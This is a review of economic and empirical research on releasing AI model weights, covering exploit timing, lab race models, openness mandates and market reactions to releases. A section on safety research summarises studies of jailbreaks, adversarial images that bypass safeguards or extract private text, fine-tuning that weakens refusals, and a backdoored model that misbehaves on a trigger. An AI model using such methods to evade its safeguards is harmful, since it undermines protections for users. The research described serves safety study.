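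If both the attacker and the defender have Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the estimated success rates imply that, for a single flaw, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to write a working exploit, while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. The attacker is also ahead if neither side has Mythos Preview. If only the defender has it and the attacker uses the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about twelve weeks and the patch usually comes first.

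Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best policy for Mythos was 24 weeks of early access for defenders, which would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would. They also simulated four transitions from one model to a stronger one, varying the estimated rates. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the simulations for each transition.

The two models differ mainly in what attackers can do during the window. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, attackers keep the older model until the laboratory releases the new one. Commey's attackers may find a substitute at any time, so a comparable open model from a competitor could end the head start after ten weeks. Landolt and colleagues also leave out opportunists, and combine everything else the public loses by waiting into a single cost of delay. They took their success rates from GPT-5.1, which they gave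 benchmark results and prompted to act as five kinds of security expert. The paper makes a good case that the order of access matters, but its figure of 24 weeks is much less reliable.

### The race between frontier labs

These economic models start with a finished AI system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how quickly competing labs develop the next systems.

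Three labs compete for commercial leadership, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe caused by any one of them, such as losing control of an AI system, would destroy the value of all three. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research continues throughout, so a lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability.

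A lab slows down if the reduction in danger from one more month is worth more than what the month costs. Gan calculates the reduction needed in three steps:

1. **Under a common rule**, all labs slow together and none falls behind. The only cost is waiting longer for profits, so a month is worth taking if it reduces the accumulated danger by 0.25%.
2. **A lab deciding alone** creates a third of the danger and counts only that third when it weighs its own speed. The reduction would have to be three times as large, or 0.75%.
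3. **The lab would also fall behind its rivals**, which lowers its chance of winning the prize. This adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

The general formula for the total is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs, this gives 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. A racing lab therefore needs a reduction in danger 33 times as large as a common rule would require to justify another month of delay.

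| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability. The model adds the comparison with the 69 months that the same labs would take under a common rule.

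That figure relies on another strong assumption, that each lab's computing power doubles every six months no matter how slowly its models improve. By month 69 a lab would have almost 2,900 times its initial computing power, so 0.06% of that power would exceed a racing lab's entire research budget in its first month. Real labs pay for new computing partly with revenue and investment that they might not attract if their models barely improved.

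The assumed level of danger also matters. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would allow more research and the takeoff period would last about 48 months. Below about 12%, competition would no longer explain why labs spend half their computing on capability, because impatience for profits alone would lead them to spend more than that. If safety did not improve with time, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, so even a common rule would not slow the labs.

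### When one lab holds back

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three adopt it, the chance falls to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that all three would achieve together.

Most of the danger remains because the other two labs keep working. If they did not react at all, the chance would be about 61%. In Gan's main case, they slow somewhat, from 50% of their computing to 35%, which accounts for the remaining improvement. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value, the other two would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

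Requiring more safety work does not slow the race either. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but their faster capability research would offset part of the benefit.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in Gan's model choose one speed at the start and cannot respond to what the others do later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate, and the firms face danger only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety.

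Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race side by side, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. If they slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing together is worse for both once its danger exceeds the equivalent of a constant 5% yearly chance of disaster. More generally, the threshold is (1 − g) times the profit growth rate from racing, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed.

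Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when danger is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At high levels, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any rule. Gan's model, in which restraint is one-sided, may therefore understate what labs could achieve by monitoring and responding to one another.

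Secrecy makes this harder. A firm that can improve its models in secret for some time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms therefore need to know how capable each other's internal models are, which they could learn without publishing any weights.

### When labs share everything

In Gan's model, labs also slow to the pace set by the common rule if each immediately publishes all its findings about capability. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so moving faster no longer improves any lab's chance of winning. Each lab's research also brings both the profits and the danger closer for everyone, so the lab weighs the two as the industry as a whole would.

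In this model, sharing removes the reward for speed, which is unexpected because sharing usually makes research faster. Dean Ball describes a similar effect when he objects that open weights discourage investment in the frontier. Ball regards the effect as a loss, but in this model it prevents a catastrophe.

The result requires complete and immediate sharing, and publishing weights falls well short of that. A download does not include the failed experiments, training methods and data that would help a rival build the next model. A developer can also keep a stronger model private, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Even a short delay in sharing restores part of the competition between labs. Under the economic model's assumed values, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and six months improve them by 57%. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who receive the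 findings too.

The model also includes no separate cost of contributing to the shared research. Real labs could save billions by letting others do that research, so full sharing might slow development below the pace labs would choose if they decided jointly.

Partial sharing could have the opposite effect if it helped more companies reach the frontier while they kept their own findings secret. With two labs, each lab in the model spends 11% of its computing on capability. With three labs the share is 50%, and with four it reaches the maximum of 95%. These figures assume that adding a lab does not increase the total danger at a given pace. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the overall chance of catastrophe still rises in every case Gan calculates.

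A forum post titled *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* uses a simpler model in which a closed lab earns money only from its lead over the best free model. Suppose users value the free model at 10, the lab's current model at 12 and a planned upgrade at 15. Upgrading would raise the lab's earnings per user from 2 to 5. If a free model then reaches 13, upgrading would raise them only from 0 to 2. The lab now has less incentive to race, even though it earns nothing unless it upgrades. The calculation leaves out governments, which might spend more on AI if an open model convinced them that they could catch up.

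Theory therefore does not show whether publishing weights speeds up or slows down progress at the frontier. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, give a reason to doubt that a general answer exists. They model a winner-takes-all race in which each developer can share all of its work, only part of it, such as the weights, or none. They prove that even deciding whether such a race has a stable outcome of a certain kind is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large case.

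### When a disclosure mandate helps

A government might require openness because a company's interests can differ from the public's. Commey notes that this applies to both closed and open developers. A closed developer protects its subscription revenue whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer, and an open developer may win users while others bear the harm from misuse. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents a model in which a company has more reason to stay closed the further it is ahead of the best open alternative.

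*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a government forces a developer to be fully open. The developer charges another company, the deployer, to use its model in an application. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen's weights and also sells access to hosted versions. In a second period, a competing developer offers an alternative.

Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer improves and uses its application more. But published tools and information also make it easier to switch to the competitor. The deployer's experience works the other way, because much of what it has learned applies only to the model it already uses. It stays if the savings from experience are at least as large as the help that openness gives the competitor. The developer has three strategies:

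| Strategy | Fee | Openness | What the deployer does later | Effect of a full-openness mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Switches to the competitor | None |
| Defend | High | Restricted | Stays | Welfare rises |
| Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays | Welfare may rise or fall |

The developer chooses Harvest when experience matters little, and moves to Defend and then Dominate as experience matters more. Under Dominate, the developer charges a low fee now because heavy use builds the experience that keeps the deployer from switching later. Full openness makes the competitor so attractive that a low fee now would no longer keep the deployer, so the developer raises its fee while it still can.

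The balance can shift quickly. In one illustrative case that Xu and colleagues use, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per unit of use, and the formulas give these results:

| Strength of learning from experience | Total welfare without a mandate | Total welfare with a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 134 | 154 |
| 0.26 | 159 | 154 |

The mandate raises welfare by about 15% with the weaker learning but lowers it by about 3% with the slightly stronger learning. In the second case, the higher fee cuts the deployer's early work on its application from 5.4 to 3.1 units, and the later improvement from 13.6 to 14.1 is too small to make up for it.

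The losses occur in only a small part of the range in this example, and only if the developer was charging little in the hope of keeping its customer. They also depend on the assumption that the developer can choose only between two fees, one five times the other. If the deployer's experience carries over to other models, the losses can disappear, because the customer is then harder to keep in any case. A regulator considering a mandate would therefore want to know how much work it takes to move an application from one model to another.

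Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and leave out safety. Their results concern downstream innovation and do not show whether a mandate would reduce investment in frontier models.

### Penalties and the definition of open source

Most governments have not required full openness, but some offer advantages to developers who choose it. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examine how developers respond to such a rule's threshold, which is how open a model must be to qualify, and its penalty, which is the extra regulatory cost for a model that does not qualify.

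Openness is a number from 0 to 1 in their model. A developer that opens its model gives up some revenue from selling access and pays to document and release it. In return it gains reputation, and its users take over some of the hosting costs. The developer meets the threshold if the penalty is larger than the net cost:

penalty > threshold × (lost revenue + release costs − reputation − saved hosting costs)

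Suppose a model brings in revenue of 1 and its developer would keep half. Release costs are 1, the reputational gain is 0.1 and the saved hosting costs are 0.01. For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.70, which is more than the 0.5 the developer would keep. A threshold of 0.9 would require a penalty of about 1.25. If the model performed five times as well and its revenue and costs grew in proportion, the penalties would have to be five times as large.

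Qiu and colleagues allow the developer and the company adapting its model to renegotiate how they divide the revenue, so the full results are less simple. They find several possible outcomes:

- **Both companies gain.** This can happen when the original model performs poorly. The rule pushes the developer to open it, and the other company improves it enough to leave both better off.
- **The developer loses and the other company gains.** When the original model is already good, opening it encourages others to adapt and improve it, but the developer gives up valuable revenue.
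- **Both companies lose.** If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and stays closed. Nobody gets a more open model.
- **The developer withdraws.** If the threshold and penalty are both very high, it may not release the model at all.

A rule written when models were weak can therefore have a different effect after they improve. A penalty that once persuaded developers to open their models may become an ordinary business expense for the developer of a much stronger model.

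Qiu and colleagues generally treat more openness and better performance as beneficial. Their model leaves out safety risks and competition among several developers, so it cannot show whether a government should want the most capable language models to be open.

None of the releases in Mozilla's survey met the Open Source Initiative's standard on data. If a government reserved its exemption for models that meet it, a developer that now publishes only weights would have to disclose much more to qualify. If the exemption weren't worth the extra disclosure, the rule would give that developer no added reason to publish its weights.

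## Before-and-after studies of major releases

Economic theory does not settle whether publishing a model's weights helps or hinders innovation, so researchers have also looked at what changed after particular releases. They have studied programmers' activity after Meta released LLaMA, bond yields around 47 releases of open and closed models, and share prices after the release of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. These studies use difference-in-differences and event-study methods.

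### How the methods work

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that the event should have left alone. Suppose language-model researchers make 10 code contributions a week before a release and 16 after it, while other programmers go from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 4 contributions a week:

(16 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 4

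The calculation uses the other programmers' increase to estimate what the researchers would have done without the release. This is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but economists can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the release. They also have to assume that nothing else affected one group more than the other at the same time, and that the release did not change the other programmers' behaviour.

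An event study measures unusual share-price movements around a date. If a share falls 5% on a day when the market's fall would normally lower it by 2%, its abnormal return is −3%. Researchers add up these abnormal returns over several days. They have to assume that investors learned something new from the event and that no other important news moved the price during those days. Averaging over many events helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out, unless developers tend to release models when such news is more likely. Prices also reflect only investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

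### Programmers' activity after LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi studied how this affected activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. Habibi followed about 6,400 language-model researchers and 4,800 other GitHub users for 21 weeks. Relative to the other users, the researchers' contributions rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the statistical method.

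The researchers' activity was already trending upward before the release, which could account for part of the increase. If the release came in the middle of the 21 weeks, the average week after it was about ten and a half weeks later than the average week before it. Researchers whose activity was already growing 3.3% a week faster than the comparison group's would then show a 40% increase, the lowest estimate, even if Meta had released nothing. An earlier trend could plausibly explain that estimate, but to explain the highest, 140%, it would have to be very steep, with activity growing 8.7% a week faster than the comparison group's.

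The comparison group is also a problem because its members did not work on AI. Language-model researchers had many reasons to write more code that spring which did not apply to, say, web developers. ChatGPT had appeared three months before LLaMA, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 18 days after Meta announced LLaMA, so most of the period after LLaMA was also after GPT-4. Researchers in other areas of AI, such as robotics, might have made a better comparison group, although some of them probably used LLaMA too.

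Contributions dipped in the first week after the announcement and rose only later. Restricted access would explain the delay, since at first only people approved by Meta could get the weights, but it does not explain the dip. Because the rise came later, it is also harder to distinguish from a response to GPT-4.

Only academics published more code. Researchers at companies may have worked with LLaMA in private, or Meta's restrictions may have kept them from using it. Either way, the study provides little evidence about commercial products.

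*Beyond Code* (2025) has a closer comparison group. It studies Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing Italian GitHub users with users in France or Portugal, who live under the same EU data law and also mostly speak a first language other than English. It estimates the effects of the ban's start and end separately. If Italian activity moved one way when the ban began and the other way when it ended, a steady trend could not explain both changes.

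Researchers cannot easily study the effects of open weights by comparing people with and without access. Italy could interrupt access to ChatGPT because OpenAI ran it on its own servers, but no government could have taken LLaMA away from everyone who had downloaded it. A release also reaches most of the world at once, leaving few unaffected people to serve as a comparison group.

### Why GitHub activity is not innovation

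A contribution on GitHub can be a new training method or a corrected spelling mistake. One programmer may submit a week's work as a single change, while another may split it into twenty. If hundreds of people separately write similar code to run LLaMA on a laptop, the number of contributions rises by much more than the number of new ideas.

Activity also increases with publicity. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) found that AI projects on GitHub gained more code changes and contributors after someone posted them on Hacker News, a technology forum. LLaMA received much attention, especially after the leak, so some of the increase may have come from curiosity that soon faded.

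GitHub data can also understate innovation, because private code, scientific papers and finished products may leave little trace there. Habibi's study is reasonable evidence that researchers quickly started working with LLaMA. Someone would need to follow what became of the code to find out whether they invented more than they otherwise would have.

### Bond yields around open and closed releases

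A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying the bond at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Both beliefs should reduce demand for bonds and raise yields.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

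Most of the models in that research were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of that research to 23 open and 24 closed models, adding releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Long-term yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The table gives the changes in basis points over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

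| Measure | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term government bonds, median change | About −10 | About +10 | About 20 |
| 30-year government bonds, regression | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| 30-year inflation-protected bonds, regression | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The regression estimates a separate effect for each day of the window, relative to the general trend in yields, and then adds them up. It also allows for overlapping windows. Inflation-protected bonds moved less because expected inflation rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

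Björkegren found that the average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero. This may resolve a puzzle in the earlier research, which implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. That would be a very large effect for a few product launches, given that yields averaged about 4.25%.

Open models also tended to score lower than closed ones, and many were Chinese. Björkegren therefore divided the releases by test score and by distance from the frontier, and compared Chinese with other open models. None of these comparisons showed a consistent difference in yields like the one between open and closed models.

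### Possible reasons for the difference

Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to invest. A large technology company can often pay for its AI projects out of profits, but a smaller company may need a loan to adapt an open model and buy computers to run it. If investors expect many companies to borrow, yields should rise. Of the proposed explanations, this has the clearest connection to downstream innovation, though it covers only what companies will spend, not whether they will produce anything useful.

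Investors may also care about who profits from AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the possibility that the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of their income and buy safe bonds. That would push yields down. Open models might lower yields less if they spread the gains more widely.

Public finances could also explain why yields fall around closed releases. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. But if open models also raise productivity, yields should fall around open releases too, unless investors expect open models to generate much less tax revenue.

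In the simplest economic model in Andrews and Farboodi's study, falling yields mean that investors either expect consumption to grow more slowly or have become less worried about extinction and less hopeful about limitless abundance. Open releases would then have the opposite effect on investors' beliefs. This is hard to believe, since open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when general AI would arrive shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release. Björkegren accepts that the pattern may have some other cause.

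### Weaknesses in the bond results

The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. For 30-year government bonds, changes as large as those around closed releases would occur by chance at most about 1% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for open releases. Björkegren also compared the median changes with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. The rise around open releases mostly fell within the range that contained 90% of the random results. In windows of five days on either side of a release, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend. These tests gave stronger support for a difference between open and closed releases than for the rise around open ones.

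The windows overlap heavily. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, but the period has only about 700 trading days, so each day falls in about two windows on average. For example, gpt-oss and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so their windows share 29 of 31 trading days. The regression divides almost the same bond movements between an open release and a closed one by assuming that their effects add together.

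Other news can also affect the results. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors seeking safety were buying government bonds and driving yields down. The pattern remained when Björkegren left out one or two pairs of releases, so no single event of this kind explains all of it, but in some of these tests the difference was no longer statistically significant. A more general problem would arise if developers of open and closed models tended to choose different times for their releases.

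The results of the two bond studies are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which both published their models' weights. Closed models still make up most of that larger sample, so the average could obscure a rise in yields around open releases, but the result does not support Björkegren's finding. Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, while Björkegren found no meaningful difference of this kind.

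Björkegren's sample leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, and it ends before the release of Kimi K3. Extending the study to the many open releases since then would be a useful test.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 at release

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares two releases that alarmed investors. Both models were close to the frontier when they appeared, but only R1 was unusually cheap.

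| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Standing at release | About level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning | Third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests |
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| Closed competitors' prices | o1-preview: $15 / $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 / $30; Claude Fable 5: $10 / $50 |

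R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $5.6 million for the base model, excluding earlier research and experiments, and $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. Stanford's AI Index had estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $79 million. DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported, and later analyses questioned them.

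Kimi K3's price per token makes it look cheaper than it was, because it used about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, and $712 with GLM-5.2, an open model that scored somewhat lower. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, at about half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol.

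### How share prices reacted

The main American indices fell by almost the same amount in both cases, but the largest losses fell on different companies.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
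| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga argues that R1 led investors to think AI developers would need fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. K3 gave investors no such reason to expect lower demand for chips, but it was a new competitor for other companies selling models near the frontier. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open one that accepted images and video. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, lost little, perhaps because they have large businesses in other areas.

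This account is plausible, but Taboga calls the evidence descriptive because the figures are simple price changes that don't separate the effect of a model from other events. Both periods were during earnings season. The July period also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that some of the other news may have pushed prices up, so the models' effect could have been larger than the observed falls.

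Taboga also used some judgement in choosing the dates. R1's period covers one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's close, a week after the release. Taboga chose it because market commentary linked that day's fall to R1, but choosing a period after seeing when prices fell makes it more likely to contain a large fall. Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025, so the figures cannot show whether R1 would have hurt them too.

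The timing of K3 matters even more for the question of openness, because Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet published them when the markets reacted. Investors may have responded to the prospect of free weights, or just to a strong new model with a paid API. A closed model from a new Chinese developer could have hurt Zhipu too.

Share prices are also a poor guide to what happens next. Taboga notes that Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. R1 may not have caused this growth, but investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to collapse were wrong.

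### Companies that use AI

If open models help downstream innovation, companies that use AI should benefit even when AI suppliers lose. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Open-source generative AI and firm value*, using R1's release. American companies that had adopted generative AI, or planned to, gained 1.2% in value relative to other companies, after adjusting for general market movements.

Zhao's July 2025 draft classed a company as highly exposed to generative AI if its managers had mentioned the subject on calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. The 733 companies that met this test gained about $200 billion in total. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which the main comparison left out, averaged abnormal returns of −4.6%.

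The gains were larger among companies that were short of money and those with more secrets to protect, such as companies that spend heavily on research. This is what one would expect if investors valued being able to run a good model cheaply on private machines. Companies with high exposure later talked more about using DeepSeek and were more likely to include it in code they published on GitHub. The gains did not reverse over the following month, so they probably reflected more than brief excitement.

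But R1 was both open and extremely cheap. A closed model at the same price would also have helped companies that were short of money, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the open weights. The larger gains among companies with confidential data are better evidence for the value of openness, because the weights let those companies use R1 without sending data to an outside supplier.

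Donald Trump was inaugurated on the day R1 was released. Zhao found no similar effect when grouping companies by how often they mentioned tariffs or the presidential election, which makes a political explanation less likely. But these checks would not rule out the effect of other AI news. On 21 January, the first trading day in the study, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Investors may have expected Stargate, like R1, to help companies that use AI.

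### Start-ups, patents and products

No published study appears to have measured how releasing a model's weights changed the number of start-ups, patents or new products. The closest studies concern closed models or make a different kind of comparison. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds a surge in new companies after the release of ChatGPT. It usefully compares areas with different histories of patenting, but ChatGPT is a closed product.

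*Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?* (Impink and Wright, 2025) compares software start-ups that used generative AI in open product development with matched start-ups that did not. Those that used it raised about 15% less funding, especially in markets with many similar adopters. Among start-ups aiming at broad markets, those that adopted a tool within six months of its release raised about 30% more.

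These results could mean that a widely available tool helps early adopters until everyone else has it. They could also mean that weaker start-ups were more likely to rely on such tools, if the matching missed differences in quality. It is unclear how much the results depend on openness, because another version of Impink and Wright's abstract describes the same percentages as effects of generative AI in general. Funding is also an imperfect measure of innovation, because a start-up that can build its product more cheaply may need to raise less money.

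Some supporters of open models acknowledge this gap in the evidence. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* leaves to future studies the question of whether open AI leads to more start-ups, more patents or more efficient research. In ProMarket, Haese and Peukert write that the case for using openness to govern AI "rests on theory more than evidence".

A better study could use differences in how much people benefit from a release. Companies that cannot legally send their data to an outside server, for example, gain more from open weights than companies that already use a hosted model. If the companies with restricted data filed more patents or launched more products after a strong open release, but not after an equally strong closed one, that would be much better evidence that openness itself made the difference.

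## What open weights are used for in published research

Language-model researchers became more active on GitHub after LLaMA's release, but counts of code changes don't show what they did with the model. Papers describe their methods, so readers can often tell how the researchers used a model and whether they needed its weights.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) sorted papers this way in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose eight families of open-weight models released between 2019 and April 2024, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 3, mainly for popularity and test scores. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Both totals count a few papers twice because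 they covered more than one family.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 195 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the models in 129 of them, always by prompting (sending text and studying the reply). None of these researchers had fine-tuned a closed model, although OpenAI sold that service. Miller and colleagues therefore searched separately for fine-tuning studies and added eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

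### Eight uses of a model

The percentages below are shares of the papers that needed weights. They add up to more than 100% because many papers combined several uses.

| Use | Share of papers | Possible through a closed API? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly | Ohio State researchers trained several models on chemistry data, and one beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks |
| Examining internals | 27% | Barely | Researchers worked out how certain layers help a model predict the next word |
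| Compression | 27% | No | Nvidia cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and it outperformed others of that size |
| Other modification | 16% | No | Meta altered how Llama 2 tracks word order so that it could handle longer documents |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No | Researchers trained Llama 2 further on a large collection of medical articles and guidelines |
| Combination | 8% | No | Cairo University researchers joined an image model to a language model to draft chest X-ray reports |
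| Hardware testing | 1% | No | Researchers ran a compressed model based on Llama 3 on a laptop and a Xiaomi phone |
| Prompting | Left out | Yes | Researchers tested 26 open and closed models on programming problems |

Continued pretraining differs from fine-tuning mainly in scale. It uses a large body of ordinary text and changes most or all of the weights. The boundary is vague, so Miller and colleagues mostly followed the terms the papers used.

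They left out papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, because closed models allow that too. The percentages therefore don't describe all research with open models, and the contrast between seven uses and one comes partly from how they chose the papers. Their comparison of what each kind of access allows is stronger evidence.

### What an API leaves out

Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their benchmark because it was more flexible than its competitors. In June 2025 a customer could choose among eight models, upload up to 512 megabytes of examples, pick one of three training methods and adjust three settings. The customer could watch the error rate during training but could not see which weights changed or try a new training method. OpenAI had halved the upload limit during the study, which could have interrupted a project that relied on the old limit.

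Most of these restrictions are commercial choices. A closed developer could let outsiders examine a model's internal values or run their own training methods on its servers, but this might expose its intellectual property. Only some work requires a copy of the weights, such as testing how a model runs on a particular phone.

Since these papers were written, OpenAI has added direct preference optimisation to its API, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Miller and colleagues still counted it as a use of open models because the API didn't offer it at the time of the research. A few of the fine-tuning papers didn't state how much data they used, so it was impossible to tell whether the API would have been enough.

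Research can also depend on something a developer has published other than the trained weights. One of the most influential papers in the sample presented a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. The researchers demonstrated the method on GPT-2, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. The method changes how a computer calculates attention without changing what the model has learned, so GPT-2's published design arguably mattered more than its weights.

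### Looking inside a model for safety

Safety researchers use open weights to find out why a model refuses a dangerous request and what makes that refusal fail. Researchers in Singapore found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to refusing harmful requests, and edited them. The altered models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and still performed well on harmless requests. The researchers had to read and change the weights, which they could not have done through an API.

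Weights also help researchers find attacks. In another study, researchers used a model's internal calculations to work out how small changes to an image would alter the model's answer. They then made images that controlled the output more than 80% of the time, including some that broke the model's safeguards or extracted private text from the conversation. Defenders can learn from this, but an attacker with the weights can make the same calculations.

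Some important safety research needs only an API. One team used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of adversarial examples, and the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its refusals. The API was enough to measure the change in behaviour, but the team could not use it to see what had changed inside the model.

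It is less clear whether safety researchers need the weights of the most capable models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, argue in *Position* that small models can often stand in for large ones. They cite two experiments with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

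In the first experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to misbehave whenever it saw a trigger, then found a vector that almost eliminated the behaviour. When they translated the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In the second experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights had much the same effect in a Llama model with 8 billion. Computing for both experiments cost less than $80 in total.

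Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring every frontier developer to publish a small model trained on the same data as its large one, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. They estimate that an 8-billion-weight version would cost about $93,000. If the approach worked, outsiders could do much of their safety research without anyone releasing frontier weights.

The experiments are still far from frontier scale. For a model the size of Kimi K3, even the smallest permitted version would have 14 billion weights, more than the largest model in either experiment. A dangerous behaviour that appears only in very large models might also be absent from the small version, so researchers couldn't study it there.

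### Which models researchers choose

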